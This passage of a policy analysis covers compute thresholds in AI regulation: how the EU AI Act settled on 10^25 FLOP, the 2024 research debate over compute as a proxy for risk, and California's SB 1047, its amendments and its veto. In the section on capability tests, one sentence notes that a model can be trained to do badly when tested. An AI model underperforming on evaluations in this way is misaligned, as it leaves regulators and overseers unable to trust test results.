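The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that kept two tiers but let developers comply through codes of practice. On 28 November the Presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a full legal draft based on this compromise, in a second Council of the EU note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft called the upper tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumed that models above 10^26 FLOP belonged to it. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would also qualify, whatever its compute. The duties were lighter than in October. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack, but the draft no longer required approved outside testers or regular audits.

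The Future Society asked for a much lower threshold in the same weeks. In a December analysis, it reported that proposals in the negotiations ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, and it recommended stricter duties from 10^24. To argue that such duties would be cheap, it estimated the cost of complying with Parliament's Article 28b, the most demanding text under negotiation. For a model of 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was about €820,000, covering five extra staff for three months, an outside evaluation, and documentation with a quality management system. This was 1.34% of the investment in the model, falling to 0.42% at 10^25 and 0.07% at 10^26.

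These percentages depend on a high estimate of investment. The Future Society assumed that a developer buys its chips outright and spends €41 million on staff over a year, a figure based on half of OpenAI's staff costs. This put the investment in a 10^25 FLOP model at €234 million, whereas the European Commission later estimated that training one costs tens of millions of euros. Compliance costs of around €1 million would be a few per cent of the Commission's figure, which is still modest for a company that can afford the training run.

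The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, and the last trilogue opened on 6 December. The negotiators dealt with foundation models in a first session of 22 hours and reached a deal on the whole Act late on 8 December. Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, counted 37 hours of talks. By then, the threshold had dropped to 10^25 operations. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out* placed the result on models close to the Commission's compromise, while its report on the final deal said that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Both descriptions are fair, since the Act combines the Commission's tiers and codes of practice with the binding duties that Parliament wanted.

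| Text | Models with the heavier duties | Compute threshold | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | None | Not applicable |
| Presidency note, 17 October | "Very capable" models | Level expected of the best models of 2024/25 | Decision by the AI Office |
| Presidency draft, 28 November | Models with systemic risk | 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 business users, or designation |
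| Agreement, December 2023 | Models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Designation |

The reason for this tenfold cut is not documented. The November draft does not justify 10^26, the figure also used in the American executive order four weeks earlier. In its later explanation, the Commission says that 10^25 is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, but does not mention the higher figure or say who asked for the change. The Future Society had wanted a lower threshold and got one, but not the one it requested, which is too little evidence to credit it with the result.

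Negotiators may have lowered the threshold to 10^25 to fit a change in how the drafts defined the upper tier. In October the tier was for models *beyond* the state of the art, so it made sense to set a threshold that no existing model had reached. The November draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, but it kept the threshold above every model then known. The Future Society put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and found no model above 10^26. A presumption set at 10^26 would therefore have missed the models that the definition described, and lowering it to 10^25 fixed this. It is unknown whether the negotiators reasoned this way.

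Very few models exceeded the new threshold at the time. The Future Society counted two, GPT-4 and a model from the American company Inflection that it marked as unconfirmed. It counted eight more between 10^24 and 10^25. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) named GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reported that Commission officials declined to give a list and said companies were best placed to assess their own models.

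### How Articles 51 and 52 work

Parliament and the Council signed the final Act on 13 June 2024. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities.

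Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Under the November draft, the two weeks began only once the model met the condition, so the final text brings the notice forward to the planning of a training run.

The developer can rebut the presumption by arguing in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has notified it about, it can designate that model as posing systemic risk.

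For a model below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
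- results on tests of capability, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users, and its number of registered end users.

The November draft had listed only parameters or data, training cost, and benchmark performance. It had also put any model with 10,000 business users in the top tier. The final Act makes this one consideration among several, so a popular but unremarkable model can stay out of that tier. The longer list also partly addresses Google's objection that small or distilled models might be dangerous, but only if officials or the panel notice such a model and act. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

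The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, and add benchmarks and other indicators, by delegated act, a legal measure it writes itself. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Presidency had wanted implementing acts, which give member states more say during drafting, but told the ambassadors in November that it might have to give way to Parliament on some of these powers. The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, whereas more efficient hardware could support raising it because it makes compute cheaper. Commission officials said in December 2023 that the figure might be raised or lowered.

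### How both sides judged it

The day after the deal, Hacker, who wanted stronger rules, called the duties on top-tier models "fairly comprehensive and good" but said the threshold was too high because it covered so few models. By The Future Society's count, a threshold of 10^24 would have put about ten models from six companies in the top tier instead of two.

Opponents of regulating models objected to the tier itself. Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that France tried to block the Act even after the December compromise. The legal article *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a special category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with a law based on risk, because the danger depends on how people use a model. The Brussels think tank CERRE argues in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* that rules tied to training compute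 may favour particular technologies and business models without reliably identifying the riskiest ones.

Hacker's complaint soon weakened because developers kept using more compute. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was well above the threshold, about a week before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. By the time the duties on general-purpose models applied in August 2025, some companies were asking the Commission to raise the threshold. The Presidency's October plan to target the models of 2024 and 2025 would probably have produced a higher threshold and a smaller top tier. But a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption, even though anyone could download its parameters.

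## The 2024 research dispute over compute as a measure of risk

The United States and the EU both adopted compute thresholds before researchers had written much about whether training compute is a good way to identify dangerous models. In May 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI defended the practice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Two months later, Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker headed a research lab at Cohere, a company that develops language models. Her essay became the basis of Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers.

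The two papers disagree about what a crude measure of risk is useful for, but they agree on some points. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Hooker grants that a count of operations doesn't depend on the hardware a developer uses, and that cloud providers might be able to infer it.

### Compute as a first filter

According to Heim and Koessler, more training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, lower error usually brings greater capability, and greater capability usually brings greater risk. Each relationship is only approximate. Larger models have done worse on a few tasks, and the harm a capable model can do also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore would not use compute to make the final decision about which safeguards a model needs.

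They would use compute to decide which developers to question. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they valued it because developers can estimate it before training and only well-funded ones can afford large amounts. Assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, they estimated that the compute for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Compute is also fairly hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes much the same case.

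The principle is that a measure that is easy to apply but crude should trigger only light duties. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the test results would then determine the safeguards. The developer could take precautions such as tighter security from the start and drop them if the model proved harmless. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it starts a full ecological assessment.

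By this standard, Heim and Koessler approved of the 2023 executive order and mostly approved of the AI Act. The Act's duty to reduce risks goes further than compute alone can justify, so they wanted the codes of practice to tie specific safeguards to test results. They also thought most AI rules should ignore compute, because problems such as bias in hiring software and breaches of copyright can occur at any scale.

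### Small models that beat larger ones

Hooker's evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores for models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes such gains to cleaner training data and to improved training after pre-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. Those steps add little to the compute total.

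These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear because they rank models by parameters and ignore the amount of training data. An 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if its developer trains it on 22.5 times as many tokens. The examples do show that size is a poor guide to capability, as Heim and Koessler accept. The leaderboard's rising scores are stronger evidence because they suggest that developers were getting better performance from models of similar size, but longer training may explain part of the rise.

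For a compute threshold to work as a filter, the first model with a new dangerous ability must be among those trained with the most compute, but not every large model has to outperform every small one. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds published in the newsletter Transformer in autumn 2024, argues that this requirement had been met so far, since the leading language models had consistently been the ones that used the most compute.

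Hooker also objects that researchers can't say where danger begins. Forecasts of how particular skills grow with compute are unreliable and often rest on fewer than 100 models. This is a good argument against presenting 10^25 or 10^26 as the point at which models become dangerous, but a much weaker one against a reporting rule. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had used the same unpredictability as a reason for governments to ask questions early.

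Sara Hooker's complaint that thresholds ignore existing harms is partly about priorities. Large models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP already produce toxic text and leak private training data, and governments have few technical staff to address these harms. But the Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, so collecting their reports need not take many officials away from other work.

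Her argument about measurement was stronger. In mid-2024 no government had explained how to count operations for mixture-of-experts models, for several models that work together, or for training spread across many owners' machines. This problem affects even the lightest reporting rule, since a developer has to know whether it must report. Better drafting can fix much of the problem, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines settled some of these questions.

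### A fixed threshold after three years

Suppose better algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, and a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much might have some dangerous ability. After three years, a developer can reach the same ability with:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP

The law now misses every model trained with the new methods on between 1.25 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, although each could be as capable as the models that first worried lawmakers. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, the original run would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for 29 days, and the new run would occupy only 12,500 for the same time. The cost falls from $70 million to about $9 million. If compute per dollar also doubles every 2.1 years, the rate that Heim and Koessler cite, the cost falls to a little over $3 million. For the EU's threshold,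 the lower end of the range after three years is 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

Halving every year is a cautious assumption. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 results on two standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal over three years:

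| Time for the compute requirement to halve | Reduction after three years | Compute that then matches an original 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months (slow end of Ho and colleagues) | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 12 months (the example) | 8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8 months (their central estimate) | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 months (fast end) | 147 times | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives later estimates, which range from a threefold to a 60-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found, however, that small training runs gain far less than large ones. All these figures describe performance on text prediction or other general tests. Nobody has measured how quickly the compute needed for help with a biological weapon is falling.

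The fixed threshold still covers the companies with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in these runs was growing about fourfold a year. A company that started at 10^26 FLOP and kept that pace would use 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP three years later, 64 times the threshold. The law misses developers who later match the abilities of earlier models using less compute than the threshold.

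Whether a fixed compute threshold is adequate depends on the purpose of the rule. It still gives officials early warning of new abilities, through reports from the first developer to cross it, but within a few years it no longer covers every model with a given ability. Lowering the threshold restores coverage but brings in developers with much smaller budgets and gives the regulator more reports to read.

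### Inference compute and distillation

A different problem is that the training total excludes inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. A model can use more of it by reasoning step by step, producing many answers and picking the best, or reading a long document supplied by the user. Hooker thought training compute could become irrelevant if such a document contained sensitive biological data.

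Both 2024 papers cite the same research, which estimated that some improvements made after pre-training are equivalent to using five to 20 times more training compute. Hooker concluded that compute thresholds don't account for much of what makes a model risky. Heim and Koessler replied that developers can improve large models in the same ways, so models trained with far more compute should remain more capable. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin.

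In September 2024, soon after this exchange, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which did better on many tasks when it had more time. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but was unlikely to have used 10^26 operations in training. Heim and Koessler had expected such improvements to come gradually, and o1 is evidence against this, at least in those subjects. It also weakens their advice to count only pre-training compute. They had estimated that later training stages used around 1% as much compute as pre-training in most cases, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates of 10–20% of the whole training budget.

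Inference compute undermines even a simple reporting rule. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while pre-training drove progress, regulators could follow chips and energy to see who was building the next large model and roughly predict how good it would be. A report filed before training is less useful if much of the model's ability comes later. Transformer suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind o1, or even inference compute. Developers can count reinforcement learning compute because they finish that training before release, but inference compute is harder to count because it varies by user and continues for as long as people use the model.

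Distillation leaves a narrower gap in compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, the student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's 10^25 threshold, though the ratio may not hold for today's much larger models. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes a developer using distillation to stay below the EU threshold, but adds that the EU could still classify the student by its capabilities.

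If one company trains both the teacher model and the student model, it has already reported the teacher, and officials know roughly what to expect from the student. The serious case is a second company that trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. The second company's training compute may never come near the threshold, and the first company may not know that its model's outputs were used this way.

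Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, also raise the possibility that developers will stop training just below a threshold and release worse models as a result. That seems unlikely when developers who cross it only have to fill in a form, but it becomes more plausible as the duties grow more expensive.

### Biology, code and languages

A single threshold also treats different kinds of model alike. Hooker points out that models for code and biology usually need less compute than general language models, while a model that serves many languages needs more, because the languages share its limited capacity. A single threshold could therefore burden a developer for serving more languages and fail to cover a specialised biological model.

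The executive order's separate threshold for biology shows how hard this is to fix. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the threshold of 10^23 operations by a factor of six, and Hooker saw no clear sign that it was riskier than earlier models. The threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could keep such data below half of the total and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure that compute thresholds suit biology. Data quality matters more for specialised biological tools. These tools also need only about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers.

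This objection counts against using compute thresholds to trigger either reporting or heavier rules, but only for specialised models. It gives no reason to stop requiring reports from the developers of the largest general models.

### Moving thresholds and capability tests

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, opposed compute thresholds for most purposes, but in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* he called them "fine" for ensuring that the leading companies talked to the federal government. He thought they would probably be ineffective for any rule that imposed real costs on developers. Most of the proposed remedies try to make thresholds reliable enough for such rules.

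Hooker wanted thresholds that adjust automatically. Each year, regulators would examine roughly the top 5–10% of models on an index that combined compute with tests for the risks that concerned them. The EU's poverty line adjusts in a similar way because it is set at 60% of median income. Hooker's approach would give regulators a steady supply of models to examine, including ones already in use. But unlike under a fixed threshold, a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be examined, and regulators would need data from many small developers to rank the models.

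Heim and Koessler discuss tying the threshold to the compute used in the largest training run so far, or to a tenth of it. That threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had proposed lowering theirs as methods improved. The choice depends on whether a government wants to watch the leading models, which calls for raising the threshold, or to track a particular ability, which calls for lowering it. Governments could also raise the threshold if they learn that models above it are harmless.

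Testing capabilities directly would avoid using compute as a proxy, but testers struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability. Small changes in a question can produce very different answers, and a developer can choose easy tests or train its model to do badly when tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them brings regulation. Transformer argued that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on thousands of harmless models. That is a fair objection to abandoning thresholds entirely, but Hooker had proposed a ranking that would select only a small share of models for scrutiny.

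### Adding cost, or regulating companies

Another remedy is to add a cost threshold to the compute threshold. Later versions of California's SB 1047, for instance, covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost. The cost threshold keeps smaller companies exempt as computing gets cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and would buy about 3.8 × 10^26 in 2027, so the cost threshold would soon matter more than the compute threshold. Requiring both makes a rule narrower and does not address small, capable models. A rule that applied when a developer met *either* condition would cover more developers, though a distilled model could still fall below both thresholds.

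Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a larger change in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They wanted legal coverage to depend on the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this approach to banking regulation, where products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory.

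Regulating the company would cover risks that have little to do with the compute used to train any one model, such as dozens of small models working together or a foreign government stealing a valuable training method. The regulator also wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on everything it was developing.

A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking law already treats firms under common control together. They take more seriously the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models, and admit that they have no very good answer. As in the worked example above, a company that trains a model for $9 million would escape a $1 billion rule. So would one that spends $70 million on a run of 10^26 FLOP and little else, though a compute threshold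 would at least catch that run.

They also describe a compromise in which training a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under the law. California's SB 53 now uses this trigger.

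## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, which would have written a compute threshold into California law. The bill used the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order to identify the largest models, but it placed much heavier duties on their developers than the order did. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them if they were careless. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

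Most of the opposition was to the bill's duties and liability. But the threshold also drew objections, and Newsom made it central to his reasons for the veto.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill called any model subject to its rules a "covered model", and legislators rewrote the definition several times. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the version of 20 March. A model qualified if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test allowed for better algorithms, since it would have covered a later model that performed as well with much less compute.

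By 5 June, Wiener had replaced the performance test with a cost test. The bill now covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers were to estimate the cost themselves, counting only computing power at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million if an H100 chip rents for about $2.60 an hour, so the cost test would exclude models only if the price was lower. At the $1.80 that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run could exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill.

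A separate rule determined who was responsible when one company fine-tuned another's covered model. Under the 5 June text, the fine-tuned model was no longer merely a derivative if fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original's compute. Later in June, the Assembly's privacy committee replaced this percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. At or above that threshold, the fine-tuned version became a new covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it became its developer. A fixed threshold is easier to apply because a company that fine-tunes someone else's model often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original.

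According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), OpenAI's guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures, which is 65 million times as many. A customer could therefore alter a model substantially while staying far below 3 × 10^25 operations, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The committee's staff thought it unclear whether any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range of changes.

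In August the legislature amended the bill so that a fine-tuned model was covered only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million as well as using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. This made little immediate difference, because that many operations cost about $21 million even at Heim and Koessler's low price. But the final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also included the $10 million condition in its definition of a "covered model derivative". Under a literal reading, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning is cheap.

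| | 5 June | After the Assembly privacy committee, late June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuned version counts as a new model | More than 25% of the original's compute | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, and more than $10 million |
| Power to change the compute figures | None, only guidance | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |
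| Developers file with | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |

From 2027, the state's existing Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute figures every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency issued no regulation, the original figures would have stayed in force. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

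The agency could have released developers from the bill by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it below 10^26 operations would have brought in few models or none, because a model still had to cost more than $100 million. The Assembly committee's staff acknowledged that the legislature might have to change the law itself if models of 10^26 operations became cheaper than that and proved dangerous.

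### What developers had to file

Early versions of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' reports, including a yearly certificate signed under penalty of perjury. The final text required developers to send these reports to the Attorney General instead and removed the penalty of perjury.

SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a safety and security protocol before training a covered model and to send the Attorney General a copy. The protocol would set out how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut the model down. Developers could redact trade secrets and information that could threaten public safety if released, but the Attorney General could demand the full version. Within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and every year afterwards, a senior executive would have to sign a statement assessing what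 harm the model might do and how the protocol might fail. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance each year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights.

The bill did not require these filings to state the amount of training compute. California would have learned of a covered model when its protocol arrived, but not necessarily how far the model exceeded the threshold. Cloud companies would have had to keep records on any customer who rented enough computing power to train such a model, and to give those records to the Attorney General on request.

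The bill went well beyond reporting. It would have required developers to be able to shut down any covered model they controlled, and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass deaths from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to the public, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's compute cost, and up to 30% for later violations.

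### The sponsors' case for the threshold

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help to write and promote it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy. The Future Society and the California branch of the service workers' union SEIU also supported the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers.

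Wiener's explanation of the threshold to the Senate Judiciary Committee closely followed Anderljung and colleagues. He wrote that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, and that safety tests had found no hazardous capabilities in them, only warning signs that much larger models might have some. He argued that nobody could rule this out without testing, so testing should start with models larger than any yet trained. The bill's threshold also matched the executive order's, so companies would face one threshold instead of two.

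Supporters used the same number to answer fears about start-ups. Encode Justice wrote to the Assembly committee that models above 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million and did not yet publicly exist. Senator Scott Wiener's office also put the cost above $100 million. The $100 million figure was a prediction about prices until the June amendments made it a legal condition. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that the bill would also help academics and start-ups compete, presumably through CalCompute, a public computing cluster proposed in the bill.

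Wiener (2024) gives the fullest defence of the threshold in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter of 1 July to two large investors in start-ups. Y Combinator had called 10^26 a poor measure of what future models could do. Wiener replied that the threshold was meant to exclude smaller models. All the models then on public release had used less compute, and their developers had already tested them, so he saw no reason to make anyone test models of that size again. He also said the bill did not threaten start-ups, because only "large labs" could spend $100 million training one model.

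The first half of this reply holds for the models of mid-2024 but not for later ones, because better training methods would make them more capable at the same compute. The threshold was also closer to existing models than supporters suggested. In June, the Assembly committee's staff wrote that covered models would need roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. But the threshold of 10^26 operations is only 2.6 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released a month later.

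SB 1047 did not take a company's size into account, so a start-up that spent $100 million on one training run would have had the same duties as Google. Few start-ups could spend that much, and those that could were also able to afford lawyers.

The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to make outside audits compulsory, so that companies were not "grading their own homework". It also asked the committee to remove the $500 million minimum for damage from cyberattacks and from a model's own criminal conduct. The bill was later changed to require the audits, but it kept the minimum.

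### Objections, and the amendments that answered them

SIIA (2024), a software trade association, joined the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CCIA and others in a letter of 8 May. The associations predicted that the bill's thresholds would be obsolete within a year. They objected that the bill equated size with risk, so it burdened developers of large but responsible models and missed smaller models that could be more dangerous. The bill then still had a performance test, which covered models that performed similarly to one trained with 10^26 operations, and the associations said they could not tell which models would meet it.

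The associations won on that last point, and the performance test was dropped. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had also asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and Wiener had promised more clarity. Dropping the test gave developers a simpler rule, but it also removed the only provision that would have covered cheaper models with dangerous abilities. The change therefore met one of the associations' complaints while worsening another, that the bill was too narrow. The power to reset the figures from 2027 partly answered the complaint that they would become obsolete. The bill was never changed to meet the objection about size and risk, for which Sara Hooker made the scientific case at length in a July paper.

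The cost test brought new criticism. A June coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) argued that the cost of a training run can be hard to determine, and that officials would have reason to examine companies' accounts. It also argued that the test could treat competitors unfairly, because a company that trained a model for just over $100 million might face the rules indefinitely, while a rival that trained a similar model for less six months later would escape them.

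Using market prices instead of actual spending reduced the first problem, because a developer needed only its compute total and a published price. The unfairness was small over six months. At the rate of falling prices that Heim and Koessler cite, a model that cost $110 million would cost $93 million six months later. The gap would become large over several years, and no amendment addressed it.

Investors put most emphasis on the bill's effect on start-ups. Y Combinator's letter listed more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, answered Wiener on 2 August with a more detailed attack on the bill's "arbitrary and shifting" thresholds. It claimed that even young AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its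 evidence was that many had raised more than that, whereas the bill counted only spending on computing power for a single model.

The firm also warned that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. This misread the threshold, which applied to compute spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. These three were new models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The firm wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would become subject to the law. The June text defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one beyond the threshold.

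Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger case about the cost of fine-tuning. The rule then had no dollar floor, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the compute threshold far enough to cover small companies. The $10 million floor closed this gap later in August. The June text already required the Division to consider the compute used by models found likely to cause critical harm, comparable federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers, although Andreessen Horowitz complained that the Division's discretion had no limits. The final version kept these requirements and moved the Division's power to the Government Operations Agency.

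Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, opposed using thresholds to regulate models at any level. In an interview published by the firm, he argued that the $100 million test had the same flaw as the FLOP threshold, because both regulated models when the law should target people who misuse them.

### Open models and larger companies

Start-ups had a better reason to worry about models they didn't train themselves. Many build their products on models that larger companies publish for anyone to download, and those companies could stop publishing them if they might be held responsible for other people's modifications. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made this argument to Wiener in August. Lofgren (2024) also thought that the bill relied on tests that were too immature, and that it focused on hypothetical disasters while neglecting present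 harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Mozilla (2024), writing jointly with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which both support open models, expressed concern about open-source development.

Meta, the largest American publisher of such models, had raised similar points in June. It complained that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required compliance with standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Microsoft and Google also sent long letters to lawmakers, Local News Matters (2024) reported.

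Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled and by reserving a board seat for the open-source community. These amendments only reduced the worry, because developers still had to take reasonable care that derivatives of their models did not cause catastrophes. For the time being, the threshold protected open models better than the amendments did. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that even the largest Llama model of that summer fell below the threshold, and Meta's concern was about its next models.

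Academic critics mostly objected to the bill's likely effect on innovation. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, told Fortune (2024) in July that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but that SB 1047 was not one of them. Wiener replied that the bill was "a light touch, basic safety bill." Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher and founder of the start-up World Labs, wrote that the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation.

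Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a fellow California Democrat, warned that if only a few large firms had to comply, which supporters presented as an advantage, those firms could influence the regulator to protect their own position (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They suggested finding ways for small firms to meet the same requirements. Their warning is fair for any high threshold, but their remedy would have extended the requirements to the companies that most other opponents wanted to exempt. They did welcome the August amendments that made developers publish more.

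OpenAI opposed the bill without criticising the threshold. OpenAI (2024) argued on 21 August that federal agencies were better equipped to handle national security risks such as biological weapons, and that differing state laws would slow the industry down. These arguments would have applied to a state law with any threshold. The year before, OpenAI had supported federal licensing of the most capable models. Wiener replied that the company did not criticise a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI objected to the roles of the Attorney General and the new board.

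### Anthropic's requests

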